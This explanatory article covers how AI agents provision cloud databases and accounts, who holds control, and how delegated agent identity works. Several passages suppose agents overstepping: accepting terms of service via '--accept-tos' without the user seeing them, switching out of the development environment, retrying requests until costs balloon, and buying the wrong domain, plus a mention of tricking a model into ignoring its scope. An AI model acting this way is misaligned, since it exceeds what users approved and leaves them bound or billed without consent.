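# Who controls cloud infrastructure that AI agents create, and how claims about its spread can be checked

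## How cloud resources are created, and when an AI agent counts as the creator

Cloud infrastructure consists of servers, databases, storage and the services that connect them, which customers rent over a network instead of owning. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller providers let customers create and delete these resources by sending instructions from a web page or a program. For most of the industry's history, the instructions came from a person or from a program following rules a person had written. Now they also come from AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. Those actions can include renting a server or creating a database, even if the person asked only for a website and never mentioned a database. Somebody still holds the password to that database, pays for it and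 is responsible for any leak from it, but it can be hard to work out who. It is also hard to find out how many such resources exist, because the companies that publish figures tend to be the ones that sell the databases.

Provisioning means creating and configuring a computing resource such as a database, server, domain or account. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists self-service first among the essential characteristics of cloud computing. Under this definition, a customer can provision server time or storage "without requiring human interaction with each service provider", so provisioning already didn't need the provider's staff in 2011. A language model now makes some of the decisions that the definition left to a "consumer".

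### From a request to a running resource

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to build a booking app for a hair salon. The agent would write the code and create a database for the appointments, a host (a rented server that runs the app and responds to visitors), a domain name, and an access token that lets the host reach the database. It would also create a test copy of the database so that it could try changes without affecting real appointments.

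A cloud resource starts as a request to a control plane, the part of a cloud service that receives and carries out requests to create, change or delete resources. In *Control planes and data planes*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, contrasts it with the data plane, which does the service's everyday work. To launch a virtual server (a share of a physical machine that behaves like a machine of its own), the control plane has to find a physical host with room, attach network connections, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. If a hair salon keeps its appointments in a cloud database, creating the database is a control-plane request, while saving an appointment is data-plane work. An agent that only reads and writes appointments has therefore not created any cloud resources, however many appointments it handles.

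Customers can reach the control plane through a web portal, typed commands, a software library called from their own code, or a configuration file. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that all of these send requests to the provider's API, the set of instructions that its servers accept from other programs. A create request from an agent can therefore look exactly like one from a person's script, unless someone has arranged a way to mark it.

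Yang and colleagues also tested the routes by building four prototype agents, one per route. They gave each agent three provisioning tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud: create one virtual server, create three on a shared network, and connect the three to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic among them. They ran each task eight times with differently worded prompts. The agents that typed commands or wrote configuration files succeeded every time, in two steps or fewer on average. The agent that called a software library succeeded in about two thirds of its trials. The agent that clicked through the web portal succeeded in a third, and its successes took 46 steps on average. This was a small trial of GPT-4-era models, so the success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The gap between the routes will probably last longer, because a command fits on one line while the portal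 requires dozens of clicks in the right order.

A request must also be authorized by a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder make requests to a service. Neon, a company that sells databases running the open-source system Postgres, publishes sample code for agents in which a program reads an API key, creates a database, adds a table with one row, reads the row back and deletes the database. The key alone authorizes the program to create and delete the database, and it works equally well for a developer, a script or an agent.

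The provider also uses the credential to identify which account to charge. Cloud services meter what each customer uses, typically to charge for it, and the contract and the bill name an account holder, the person or organisation that the provider treats as its customer. The account on which the salon's database runs may be held by the developer or by an agent platform, a company whose product runs agents for its users and which often holds the cloud account they use. Neon supplies the databases behind apps published on Replit, which lets people build apps by describing them, but Replit tells users that they don't need to sign up with Neon or paste any keys.

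Configuration files make creation repeatable. A developer or an agent writes a file describing the infrastructure they want, such as a database, a host and the network between them. A tool such as Terraform compares this description with the current state of the account and sends the requests needed to make the account match. Running the same file in a second account creates a second copy. The file's author may be absent when it runs, or may have forgotten it, which makes it harder to say who created the infrastructure.

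### Why agents use disposable databases and branches

Databricks (2025), the data company that agreed to buy Neon in May of that year, says Neon can create an isolated Postgres database in 500 milliseconds or less. Neon itself advertises one-second provision times to people building agents. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, copying an existing database takes "seconds", whatever its size. All of these figures come from sellers, who don't state the test conditions.

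Such speed matters more to a person watching an agent write an app than to a developer who sets up one server a month. Neon reports that the agent platforms among its customers want a working database in under a second, with no login to another company's service, because a login form interrupts the user. The aim is for the user not to notice the database being created, which is convenient but is also one reason nobody may be able to say afterwards who asked for it.

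Price also matters, because an agent may build one version of an app, abandon it and build another within minutes, and each version may need its own database. Neon stores data separately from the computing process that answers queries and shuts that process down when no queries arrive, so an idle database costs little. Neon tells agent platforms that they will soon have many inactive databases and that this design makes them affordable. The low cost also gives owners less financial reason to delete databases they no longer use.

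The test copy in the salon example is a database branch, a quickly made, isolated copy of a database, usually for testing. Branches are quick to create because they use copy-on-write. A new branch starts as a pointer to the parent's data, either as it is now or, as Neon's *Branching* explains, as it was at some past moment. No data is copied at that point, so the size of the database hardly affects how long it takes to create a branch. When the agent changes something on the branch, the system stores the changed pages (small blocks of data) separately and continues to share the rest with the parent.

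*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a test of branching databases from Columbia University, gives an example of why an agent might want several branches for one small job. An agent has to add loyalty tiers to a table of customers. It makes a branch and adds the new column there, then makes a second branch from the first and fills in the column from payment histories. Tests on the second branch show that almost every customer has landed in the lowest tier. The agent makes a third branch from the first, tries different thresholds and passes the tests. It then merges the third branch into the main database and deletes the others.

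The alternatives are clumsy. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a paper on a small branching database that runs inside a web browser, lists the usual ones: copying the entire database and restoring the copy after a failure, copying the relevant rows into a scratch table and reconciling them by hand, or having the application keep its own undo log. The first gets slow and expensive as the data grows, and the second misses changes to table structure.

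Ang and colleagues also tested how well current products handle agents that create many branches. Neon, whose branching Databricks called "instant", took 25 times as long to create a branch as Dolt, a rival that runs all its branches inside one server process, and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Neon was slower mainly because it starts a separate computing process for every branch. Network delay also contributed, since the team ran Dolt on its own rented server but could only test Neon as a remote service. Dolt traded read speed for quick branching, and its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's service also allowed only 20 live branches at once, so a workload modelled on software development completed 25 of its 100 steps.

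These problems would affect an agent that searches through thousands of alternatives, but not a salon with one test branch. Ang and colleagues designed their test for a future with such agents, which may or may not arrive in that form. One of their observations, about storage, does apply to the salon. Neon says that a branch adds no storage until someone writes to it, but the system must also keep the old history the branch depends on, so a branch that nobody deletes can increase storage use as the main database changes.

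There is also a safety argument for branches. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Data Environments* that the benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, while a single failure, such as the deletion of a live database, can be abrupt and hard to reverse. They want the systems around an agent to limit damage through isolation and rollback, however reliable the agent is on average. If an agent damages the appointments on a test branch, the main database is unaffected, provided that the agent's credential does not also give access to it.

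### Who decided, who chose, who approved

Because resources can be created this quickly and quietly, "who created the database?" no longer has a single answer. It helps to ask three narrower questions: who decided that the app needed the resource, who chose its settings (such as its size, region and supplier), and who approved the request before it went to the control plane. The answers can differ between resources created on the same afternoon. The salon's developer may well have asked for a domain, picked the name and confirmed the price, while the agent made the test branch entirely by itself.

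Provisioning "without direct human instruction" is therefore a matter of degree. A request fits that description better when fewer of these answers come from a person who had the particular resource in mind. Yang and colleagues similarly grade whole agents, from "co-pilot" assistants to fully autonomous systems. Grading each request is more exact, because the same agent can have little freedom over domains and much more over branches.

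An AI agent also does not count as the creator of a resource just because no person was present when it was created. Ordinary code with no language model in it routinely creates resources unattended. People who talk about "automatic" creation often overlook this.

| Case | Who decided on the need? | Who chose the settings? | Who approved the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule adds servers under load | The engineer who wrote the rule | The same engineer | The same engineer, in advance, for every server |
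| A developer approves each of the agent's commands | The developer or the agent | Mostly the agent | The developer, each time |
| The developer tells the agent only to build the app | The agent | The agent | Nobody in particular; the developer accepted the task as a whole |
| A platform's ordinary code requests a database for every new project | The platform's engineers | The platform's engineers | The platform's engineers, in advance |

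Hardly anyone would say an AI agent created a server that was started by a scaling rule. In 2011, Mell and Grance already described capacity that grows and shrinks automatically with demand. The case is harder if an agent wrote the rule. For example, while building the salon's app, the coding agent might add a configuration file that starts a second server whenever bookings surge, and the first surge might come six months later. Plain code sends the request, but the agent decided in advance when the server would be needed and how it would be set up, just as an engineer would have. It therefore seems consistent to credit the agent, even though a log of the request might show only the scaling service.

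People can reasonably disagree about whether a developer who approves each of an agent's commands counts as the creator, depending on how much weight they give to approval. She saw each command and could have refused it, which makes the agent something like a typist who also offers suggestions. But she may have approved a command without understanding it. Yang and colleagues mention that changing an Azure virtual server from the "standard" type to the "spot" type requires destroying the server and creating a new one, and that users might wrongly assume the change is made to the running server. A developer who approves that change may not realize she has agreed to delete the server.

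Some products also require less specific approval from the user. *Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (Harrison, 2024) describes a version of Replit's agent in which the user approved a plan of features, and the agent then provisioned the database and wrote the code without a separate request for the database. Lovable, another app builder, has a permission setting for creating an app's backend (its database, logins and file storage), and the default is "Always allow". A user who has never opened the settings page has nominally approved every database in advance. It seems a stretch to call that a human instruction, though the user could have chosen a stricter setting.

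The agent told only to build the app is the strongest candidate for agent creation. According to Neon, Replit's agent detects when an app needs to keep data and adds a database for it. Someone could object that the developer had decided this already without saying so: a booking app that forgets its bookings is no booking app, and whoever orders a house has ordered plumbing. I-need-plumbing reasoning works for some apps and fails for others, as Neon's own demonstration brings out. When the user asked for a game of Snake, the agent built one that kept the high score in the player's browser, with no database anywhere. The user then asked for a leaderboard, in a prompt that never used the word "database", and the agent proposed a Postgres table to hold the scores. The request for a game had left the question of storage open, and the agent had to settle it. (The user did approve the plan for the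 leaderboard, so this example leans back a little towards human instruction.)

When a platform creates databases by default, it is harder to tell who the creator is, because the finished app looks the same as if an agent had decided to create one. According to Replit's *Database*, every Replit app now comes with a database. A user can still ask the agent to add one, and the agent then designs the tables and connects the app, apparently to a database that the platform had already made. Replit also automatically creates a second, production database when a user publishes an app whose development database contains data. Bolt, a competing app builder, says it creates a database when a project needs one, but this description doesn't specify whether a language model or a fixed check determines the need. Harrison's article attributes the creation of Replit's database to the platform in one paragraph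 and to the agent in another.

If the code runs for every project regardless of what the user typed, no model decided anything about the database, and the platform's engineers are the better candidates for its creator. The database does depend on the agent, because people on these platforms start projects by prompting one. But the same could be said of the user's web browser, so this dependence isn't enough to make the agent the creator.

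### Counting and responsibility

What counts as creation by an AI agent can greatly change a statistic. In its May 2025 announcement, Databricks said AI agents rather than humans created most of Neon's new databases, and it also quoted its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, describing them as "spun up by code, not humans". Ghodsi's phrase includes databases that a platform creates by default, while the first description, read strictly, excludes them.

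Suppose, for illustration, that in one day an app builder's ordinary code creates 1,000 databases, one for each new project, that agents create 100 more on their own judgement, and that people create 50 by hand. Ordinary code and agents together then account for 1,100 of the 1,150 databases, or 96 per cent, while agents alone account for 9 per cent. If each of the agents' databases also gets three test branches, and the vendor counts branches as databases, the agents' share rises to 28 per cent without any change in demand. A vendor could publish any of these figures in good faith. The most informative report would count the databases that an agent decided to create by itself, list separately those that a person approved individually, and leave out those that fixed code creates. This requires records of who decided and who approved, which a provider that sees only incoming requests may not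 have.

Whether a developer knows that a resource exists matters more for responsibility than who is labelled its creator. A developer who approved the creation of a database at least knows that it exists and can delete it. One who approved "a booking app" may have no idea that a test branch holds a second copy of every customer's name and phone number. Even a developer who explicitly asks for a database may not know where it is. In a post on Replit's user forum, *Confusion over Replit databases and the DB tool*, a user who had told the agent to add a database could not find it in Replit's own database tool. The agent replied that the database did exist, at Neon, and that the app reached it through a stored connection address. This is one user's anecdote, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But that user had decided a database was needed and still did not know where it was, whereas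 the salon's developer has five resources to look for and may have asked for only one of them.

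## Control over a resource: access, payment, ownership and deletion

Even after the salon's developer has found the database, she might be able to read the appointments but not delete them, or she might be paying a monthly bill for a database she has no password to. "Control" covers at least seven separate powers: to use a resource, to change its settings or structure, to grant other people access, to pay or stop paying for it, to delete it, to recover it after a deletion or a fault, and to suspend the whole account it belongs to.

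When vendors tell a user that she "owns" a database, they usually mean that she is the account holder. An account holder has most of the seven powers, but the provider still owns the machines and can suspend the account, which cuts off everything in it at once. Paying for a resource gives someone less control than it might seem. Whoever pays can usually shut the resource down by stopping payment, but this is slow and may destroy the data.

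Who can access a resource, who pays for it, who owns it and who can delete it depend mostly on whose account it is in. There are four common arrangements. The agent can work inside its user's account. An agent platform can keep databases for its users in its own account, as Replit does with Neon. The agent can open a new account in the user's name, through a protocol that the hosting and domain company Cloudflare launched with the payments company Stripe in April 2026. Or a vendor can create a database before any account exists and let a person claim it later, as Neon now does.

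| Power | User's own account | Platform's account (a Replit production database at Neon) | New account opened through Stripe | Database issued before an account (Neon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The user; the agent with her credential | The user and the published app | The user; the agent with the credential it gets back | The agent |
| Change | The user; the agent if the credential allows | The user, with Replit's tools; the agent only indirectly | The user and the agent | The agent, within small limits |
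| Grant access | The user | Replit; the user can pass on the connection address | The user | The agent, which can create a claim link |
| Pay or stop paying | The user | Replit pays Neon; the user pays Replit | The user, through Stripe, up to a limit | Nobody; Neon bears the cost |
| Delete | The user; the agent if the credential allows | The user, through Replit; Replit itself | The user and the agent | The agent; Neon after 72 hours |
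| Recover | The user, if the provider offers recovery | Replit's support staff, for seven days | The user, if the provider offers recovery | Nobody can claim it after it expires |
| Suspend the account | The provider | Neon for Replit's account; Replit for the user's | The provider | Neon |

### The user's own account

In the simplest arrangement, the user signs up with a cloud provider and gives the agent a credential. She might paste in a key or use OAuth, a standard way to let a program act on an account at another service without the password. The agent can then do whatever the credential allows. *Claimable Neon* (Landgraf and Proser, 2026) recommends this route for any agent that already has access to a Neon account, even though the product it announces is for agents without access.

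A business can lose control of its app if the cloud account is in someone else's name. Suppose a developer uses a coding agent to build a salon's booking app and opens the account under her own email address. If she leaves, the app still works, but the salon cannot pay for it, change it or delete it, and the warning goes to her when her card expires. If the salon holds the account instead, it can replace the card and revoke her credentials and any she gave to the agent. Those credentials may otherwise keep working after she has left. The company behind the coding agent could close without affecting the database, because it never held the account.

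### A platform's account

For Replit, Neon now mainly runs production databases, which hold published apps' live data. Replit has put new development databases on its own infrastructure since 4 December 2025.

In this arrangement Neon's customer is Replit, and the person who built the app has no login at Neon. In the Neon forum thread *Replit and Neon*, a user called conventional-tan described finding a Replit database suddenly empty. A rollback restored the data, but conventional-tan wanted another copy elsewhere and asked how to open the database in Neon's console. A reply explained that this was impossible because Replit creates the databases in its own Neon organisation. The user could still copy the data out by using the connection address with pg_dump, a program that saves a copy of a Postgres database.

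In *Deon database connection*, a post on Replit's forum, another user reported that the database had stopped accepting the app's password, which the user had not changed. Getting a new password seemed to require logging in to Neon with an account that belonged to Replit. The app was down in the meantime. Replit now offers a way to regenerate a production database's credentials, which might have solved the problem. Two forum posts aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but they illustrate how lacking these powers can affect users.

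Replit also prevents its agent from modifying the production database directly. But when the developer publishes the app, Replit applies to production the changes the agent has made to the development database's structure, including deleted columns. If the agent deletes the phone-number column in development and the developer publishes without checking, the salon can still lose its phone numbers.

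It can be hard to tell who pays for a database. Neon's *AI Agent integration* tells platforms to create databases for their free users in one organisation and databases for paying users in another. Neon pays for the first organisation, and the platform pays for the second after using up to $25,000 in initial credits from Neon. Under such a plan, a salon on a platform's free tier would keep its appointments in a database paid for by Neon, with which it has no contract, and either Neon or the platform could end the subsidy.

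If the developer leaves, the salon needs her Replit login to keep the powers listed in the user's column. If the card expires, the salon has to sort out payment with Replit, because Neon has no record of the salon as a customer. The most serious case is Replit shutting down, because Replit owns the organisation that contains the database.

A backup made in time would save the data. A platform can also hand over the database itself, using a feature described in Neon's *Claimable database integration guide*. The platform creates a transfer request, which expires after 24 hours unless the platform sets another period, and sends the user a link. When she signs in to Neon and accepts, the database moves to her organisation, and the platform loses access unless she grants it again. The connection address and password stay the same, so the booking app keeps running, but anyone who kept a copy of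 the password can still read the appointments until she changes it. The feature is in private preview, and the platform has to start the transfer, which a company shutting down in a hurry may not do.

### An account the agent opens

Cloudflare (2026) announced the third arrangement on 30 April in *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy*. Suppose the salon's developer has signed in to Stripe and installed Stripe Projects, the command-line tool that runs the protocol. She asks her agent to build the booking app and put it on a new domain.

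In the first step, discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services from Cloudflare and other providers, then picks the ones that fit the user's request and preferences. The user doesn't need to know what these companies sell, so the agent may well choose the supplier.

In the next step, authorization, Stripe confirms the developer's identity to Cloudflare. If her email address already has a Cloudflare account, she gets an OAuth request and the new resources go into that account, as in the first arrangement. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account without showing her a sign-up page and returns credentials to the Stripe tool, which stores them and lets the agent use them.

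Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to charge in place of a card, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

Cloudflare says that a person must still accept its terms of service, and the agent asks for a payment method if Stripe has none on file. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge code. The second may be less firm than it sounds. Among the options that Stripe provides for scripts and agents is one called "--accept-tos", which accepts providers' terms without showing a prompt. An agent could apparently add that option itself, and the developer would have agreed to terms that she never saw. (Many people agree to terms they never read,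 but they at least know that they have signed up for something.)

Stripe also enforces the $100 cap separately for each provider, so if the booking app gets its hosting from Cloudflare, its database from Neon and its text reminders from Twilio, the agent can spend $300 a month. The default is not always $100. Kernel, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, tells developers that it is often $50 and that charges above the limit will fail. The provider decides what happens to the resource after a failed charge. In *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that want to provision services for their own users, Stripe tells them not to assume that a resource will be deleted, or that it will keep working, when a limit is reached.

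This arrangement is attractive mainly because the user becomes the account holder. In *Stripe*, a write-up of a Stripe product talk, Mestci (2026) writes that the developer owns the provider account and that the provider bills her through its own token. Stripe also advertises resources "in accounts you own". If this holds in practice, the developer can open the provider's dashboard and use the powers that Replit's users lack.

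She also keeps those powers when she leaves, because the accounts at all three providers are tied to her email address and her Stripe login. The salon would have to ask her to transfer each account. She enters her card once for all three providers, so its expiry could interrupt the hosting, the database and the reminders in the same week. The provider accounts would survive if the maker of the coding agent closed. They should also survive if Stripe withdrew the product, but the salon would presumably have to enter payment details with each provider separately.

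Other companies can take Stripe's place in the protocol. An app builder with signed-in users could ask Cloudflare for an account for the salon and get a token to work in it. Under Stripe's guide, a platform can also pay with its own card for resources in its user's account, but Stripe has to enable this specially. The salon would then own the account while the platform paid the bills. If the platform closed, the salon would keep its database, but the platform would stop paying for it.

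### A database first, an owner later

The fourth arrangement requires no account at the start. At least four vendors now offer it. Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts on 19 June, and Neon announced its version, Claimable Neon, in September. Prisma issues Postgres databases in much the same way, and TiDB Cloud's *The Zero-Friction Database for AI Agents* describes PingCAP's version, TiDB Cloud Zero. All four vendors delete unclaimed resources, but after very different periods.

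| Product | Time allowed for a claim | If nobody claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare temporary account | 60 minutes | Cloudflare deletes the account and its resources |
| Prisma Postgres | 24 hours | Prisma deletes the database |
| Claimable Neon | 72 hours | The project expires |
| TiDB Cloud Zero | Up to 30 days | The vendor revokes the credentials and removes the database |

Cloudflare and Neon limit storage in an unclaimed database to 100 MB, and TiDB Cloud allows $1 of spending beyond its free quota. That is enough for a prototype of the booking app, but Cloudflare tells developers to use a permanent account for a real app.

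With Claimable Neon, the agent registers anonymously and gets credentials for a single project. When the developer returns, the agent creates a claim link that lasts 15 minutes. She opens it, signs in to Neon and chooses which organisation will hold the project. Neon revokes the agent's access tokens and the database password before the transfer is complete. This is safer than the platform handover, where the old password still works, but it can cause an outage. If she does not finish and the transfer lapses, the old password stays revoked, and the app cannot reach its database until somebody creates a new link and completes the claim.

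According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, anyone who has the claim link can take ownership of the account, so if an agent pastes the link into a public chat channel, anyone there can take over the salon's app. A platform that creates temporary accounts for its users must first get each user's agreement to Cloudflare's terms. An agent that uses Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, instead sees a message that continuing means accepting the terms, and it can continue without any person having agreed to them.

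The three mishaps would affect the salon differently under this arrangement. There is no card to expire. If the developer leaves before claiming the database, it is deleted on schedule, along with every appointment in it. If the agent's platform closed and the agent's stored secret were lost with it, nobody could make a new claim link, because Neon requires that secret. Once someone claims the database, it is an ordinary resource in their account, and the problems of the first arrangement apply.

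### How resources lose their owners

A running resource is ownerless when nobody can identify a current person or team responsible for it. The obvious cause is a developer leaving with the only login, but software that creates and manages resources for people adds other causes.

Stripe's guide for platforms distinguishes "remove", which asks the provider to take down the infrastructure, from "unlink", which only ends Stripe's management of it. If a developer unlinks the salon's test database, it disappears from her project but keeps running at the provider, where it still holds a copy of the customers' phone numbers and may still cost money. Even removing a resource does not guarantee that the provider has cancelled the old passwords, so Stripe advises platforms to check.

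A lost reply can also produce a spare resource. Suppose an app builder requests a database for the salon, the provider creates it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the app builder asks again, the provider may create a second database, leaving one unused. Many interfaces prevent this by letting the caller mark the second request as a repeat, but the preview version of Stripe's interface does not. Stripe therefore tells platforms to record each request before sending it and, if the outcome is unclear, to look for the resource and consult the user before trying again. An agent that retries every failed request would skip these checks.

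On Replit, a database could have several users and no clear owner. In Replit's older setup with Neon, copying someone's app also copied the database's connection address, so the original and the copy could share a database without either person noticing. Someone who copied a booking app, for example, could have been keeping real appointments in a stranger's database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, after telling people to move their published apps to their own databases or risk downtime and permanent data loss.

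The usual first remedy is an owner label, a short piece of text attached to a resource that names the person or team responsible for it. An agent can add one every time, unlike most developers in a hurry, but it has to know what to write. The requests that create a database at TiDB Cloud Zero or Claimable Neon have a free-text field for a tag or a source, and the vendors' sample entries are "cli-quickstart" and "example-agent". These identify where a request came from, but not whom to ask whether the database is still needed. A person's name is better until that person leaves. A role, such as the salon's manager, probably stays accurate longest.

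Stripe recommends that platforms keep a fuller record of each approval, with the price, the terms, the spending limit, the name of the person who approved it and the time. Someone investigating a database of unknown origin could use that record to answer most questions about it. But the record is in the platform's systems and may disappear along with the platform, while a label stays with the resource.

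An unlabelled test branch normally runs until someone remembers it, and a label alone doesn't delete it. If the branch has an expiry date, it is deleted unless someone decides to keep it. Expiry dates suit branches and prototypes well, but they can also remove something people need. If an agent creates a claimable Neon database at five o'clock on the Friday before a bank holiday Monday, it will expire that Monday afternoon, and the developer will come back on Tuesday to a dead link. A warning to a named owner would help, which is a reason to use labels and expiry dates together. A recovery period would also help. Replit's support staff, for example, can restore a production database for seven days after its removal.

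For the salon, a sensible policy would be to have the test branch expire after a week and to give the main database no expiry date and a label naming the salon. Expiry dates don't help manage the resources that people decide to keep. Ronald Simons, the founder of Treenia, made a similar point in a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026). He said that temporary credentials solve today's deployment problem but don't settle who will own the infrastructure and be responsible for it over time.

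### Whether agents should open accounts at all

The case for letting agents open accounts starts with users who aren't present to sign up themselves. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe an agent that works in the background until it reaches a sign-up page and stops. They add that such an agent "may choose to deploy elsewhere". That is a good commercial reason for Cloudflare to remove the page, but it is not obviously a reason for anyone else to want it removed.

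A stronger argument is that a developer who finds sign-up pages tiresome may instead give her agent the key to an account that already holds three clients' live databases. With an anonymous Neon project, the agent has credentials for that project only, so its worst mistake there can ruin a prototype. Landgraf and Proser also want agents to be able to register as agents instead of pretending to be human. Both points support small temporary accounts more clearly than permanent ones with a payment card attached.

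Criminals could use the same convenience. One commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that registering domains by hand had been holding back their ability to commit fraud. The worry is reasonable, since fraud often depends on creating many accounts easily. Under the Stripe protocol, each account still traces back to a signed-in Stripe user, and to a payment method if money is involved. When a platform sets up accounts for its users, Stripe may also ask those users for a legal name and date of birth. Stolen identities would get past some of these checks, as they do with ordinary sign-up forms.

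Cloudflare limits how fast anyone can create anonymous accounts, may reject suspicious requests, and makes the caller solve a computing puzzle first. In its sample settings, the puzzle requires 16 million calculations in sequence, which probably take seconds on an ordinary computer. This adds computing time for someone creating thousands of accounts but is little obstacle to someone who wants five, and it does not identify anybody. The 60-minute lifetime offers limited protection because a page that collects passwords may need only an hour. But the sites' addresses are under Cloudflare's workers.dev domain, which makes it harder to pass one off as a bank's site.

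Landgraf and Proser say they considered letting only agents from known companies use Neon but decided against it, partly because they wanted to see which agents would turn up and what they would ask for. They rely on the small quotas and revocable credentials to contain the risk. Those limit what Neon can lose, but a scam would mostly harm other people.

Users have complained about lock-in before. Another commenter in InfoQ's article recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts at Sentry, an error-monitoring service, that customers could reach only through Fly.io and could not transfer. Stripe's promise that users own their accounts addresses this problem, provided that the salon can still log in to each provider after it stops using Stripe.

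The hardest objection to answer seems to be that people will trust the agent too much. Patrick Hughes, a developer whose post InfoQ discusses, imagines an agent that repeats a failing request all night and runs up $400 on a task that should have cost $5. The protocol's default cap is a decent safeguard here, since it would limit the loss at one provider to $100. The protocol also offers partial protection against accidents in live systems. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents work in a development environment by default, with separate credentials, and that one that goes "off-script" won't affect production. But the agent uses the same commands as the developer, including the one that switches environments, so this seems to be a sensible default that the agent could override.

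Hughes's other example is an agent that buys the wrong domain. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, noticed that this had apparently happened in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, where the prompt asked for superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc. A spending cap would rarely prevent this mistake, because an ordinary domain costs much less than $100. Stripe tells platforms to show the user the exact service, settings and price and to get fresh approval before each creation. That would prevent the mistake if the user read the name carefully, but the user would have to be available to approve each purchase.

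## Agent identity and delegated permission

If the salon's developer can't approve each purchase, she has to give her agent a standing right to make some of them. This is a delegated permission, a right to act that one party passes to another with limits on scope and time. The developer holds the account, and she passes on part of her right to create databases when she gives the agent a credential. The kind of credential affects whether the provider can tell the agent's requests from hers, and how much else stops working when she cancels it.

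With ordinary software, a user's permission is usually clear because she clicked a particular button. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts this with agents, which must infer the limits of their authority from loose instructions such as a forwarded email or a scanned invoice. "Build me a booking app" presumably permits the agent to create a database, but it doesn't specify how many databases or how large they can be.

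### Four forms of identity

| Form | What the provider can tell apart | What someone can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own credentials | This customer from other customers, but not the agent from the person | The person's key or login session, along with everything else that uses it |
| A shared service account | Software from staff, but not one agent from another | The access of all the agents at once |
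| An identity for the running program | One program from another, but not the people it works for | One program's access |
| An identity for the agent, linked to a person | The person, the agent and who is acting for whom | One agent's permission from one person |

The first form is the easiest to set up. The developer pastes in a key she already has, or lets the agent use a browser where she is logged in. South notes that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they would the user's own, and that the two are nearly impossible to tell apart when the agent works through a browser. If the developer cancels the key, any of her own scripts that use it stop working too.

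A service account is an account for software instead of a person. A web agency might create one called "coding-agents" and give its key to every agent it runs. The account keeps working when an employee leaves. But if one of the agency's twelve agents creates 400 databases overnight, the provider's log shows only that "coding-agents" did it, and cancelling the key stops the other eleven agents as well.

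The third form gives each running program its own identity, often through a widely used standard called SPIFFE. Software on the company's machines checks which program is running and where, then issues it a signed identity document that expires soon and renews automatically. The program needs no permanent key that could leak, and the company can cut it off by stopping the renewals. The provider still doesn't learn which of the agency's clients a request was for. SPIFFE also depends on knowing and controlling the machines, as South explains, so it works poorly between organisations. For example, a database company can't inspect the developer's laptop to confirm what is running there.

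In the fourth form, the agent has its own identity, and its credential also identifies the person it acts for. South describes an access token with one field for the user and another for the agent. The provider can then log both, and the developer can withdraw one agent's permission without affecting her own login or her other agents.

The OAuth login described earlier falls between the first form and the fourth. It gives the agent's software a "client ID" that identifies the software and a separate token that the developer can cancel without changing her password. South considers a client ID inadequate as an agent's identity, since it may show which coding tool she uses but not which agent made the request. Some tools for connecting agents to services let any client register itself automatically, which South warns produces large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation.

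### One request, token by token

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed version of the fourth form. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. It uses three tokens, which are small signed records that a recipient can check for tampering. Suppose the salon's database provider accepted these tokens.

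The developer first signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and gets a user ID token. This is the same kind of token that people use for everyday logins, and it contains information about her but not about the agent.

She then registers the agent with the identity provider, or the agent's vendor does this for her in the background. Registration produces an agent ID token with a unique identifier for the agent. The token can also describe the system's capabilities and known limitations.

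The third token, the delegation token, is the new part. The developer signs it, and it might permit the agent to create one database and up to three test branches for the booking app before Friday. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token's contents), so a different agent can't combine the developer's permission with its own agent ID token.

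When the agent asks for the database, it presents these tokens. The provider checks that the signatures are valid, the references match, the permission hasn't expired or been revoked, and the request is within the scope. It then creates the database and can record that this agent asked for it on this developer's behalf. If the agent next asks for a second database, the provider refuses, regardless of the agent's reasons.

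If the developer revokes the delegation token on Wednesday, the agent can no longer use it to make requests. But the database keeps running, and any password the agent saved while creating it still works. South's white paper therefore distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing the agent, which should include transferring or shutting down the resources it owns. An organisation that only revokes access may leave behind the kind of ownerless database described in the previous section.

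South and colleagues list several drawbacks of their design. The developer may have to sign in separately for hosting, the database and text reminders, much as she would when setting up a new email program. The agent could skip these sign-ins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the provider would then have weaker assurance that the token was still valid. The identity provider could also see which services each agent uses and build a profile of its user. Few people keep a signing key, so the agent's vendor might well end up managing the developer's, and she would have to trust it not to sign permissions she had never seen.

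South and colleagues propose that a developer write the scope in plain English, have a language model translate it into machine-readable rules, and check the result. They don't trust plain English alone, because people and models can read a phrase like "sensitive data" differently and an attacker can trick a model into ignoring it. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about a named database even if someone has tricked the agent. But the developer may miss a mistake in the translation, and South and colleagues don't measure how often models make such mistakes, which they leave to future work.

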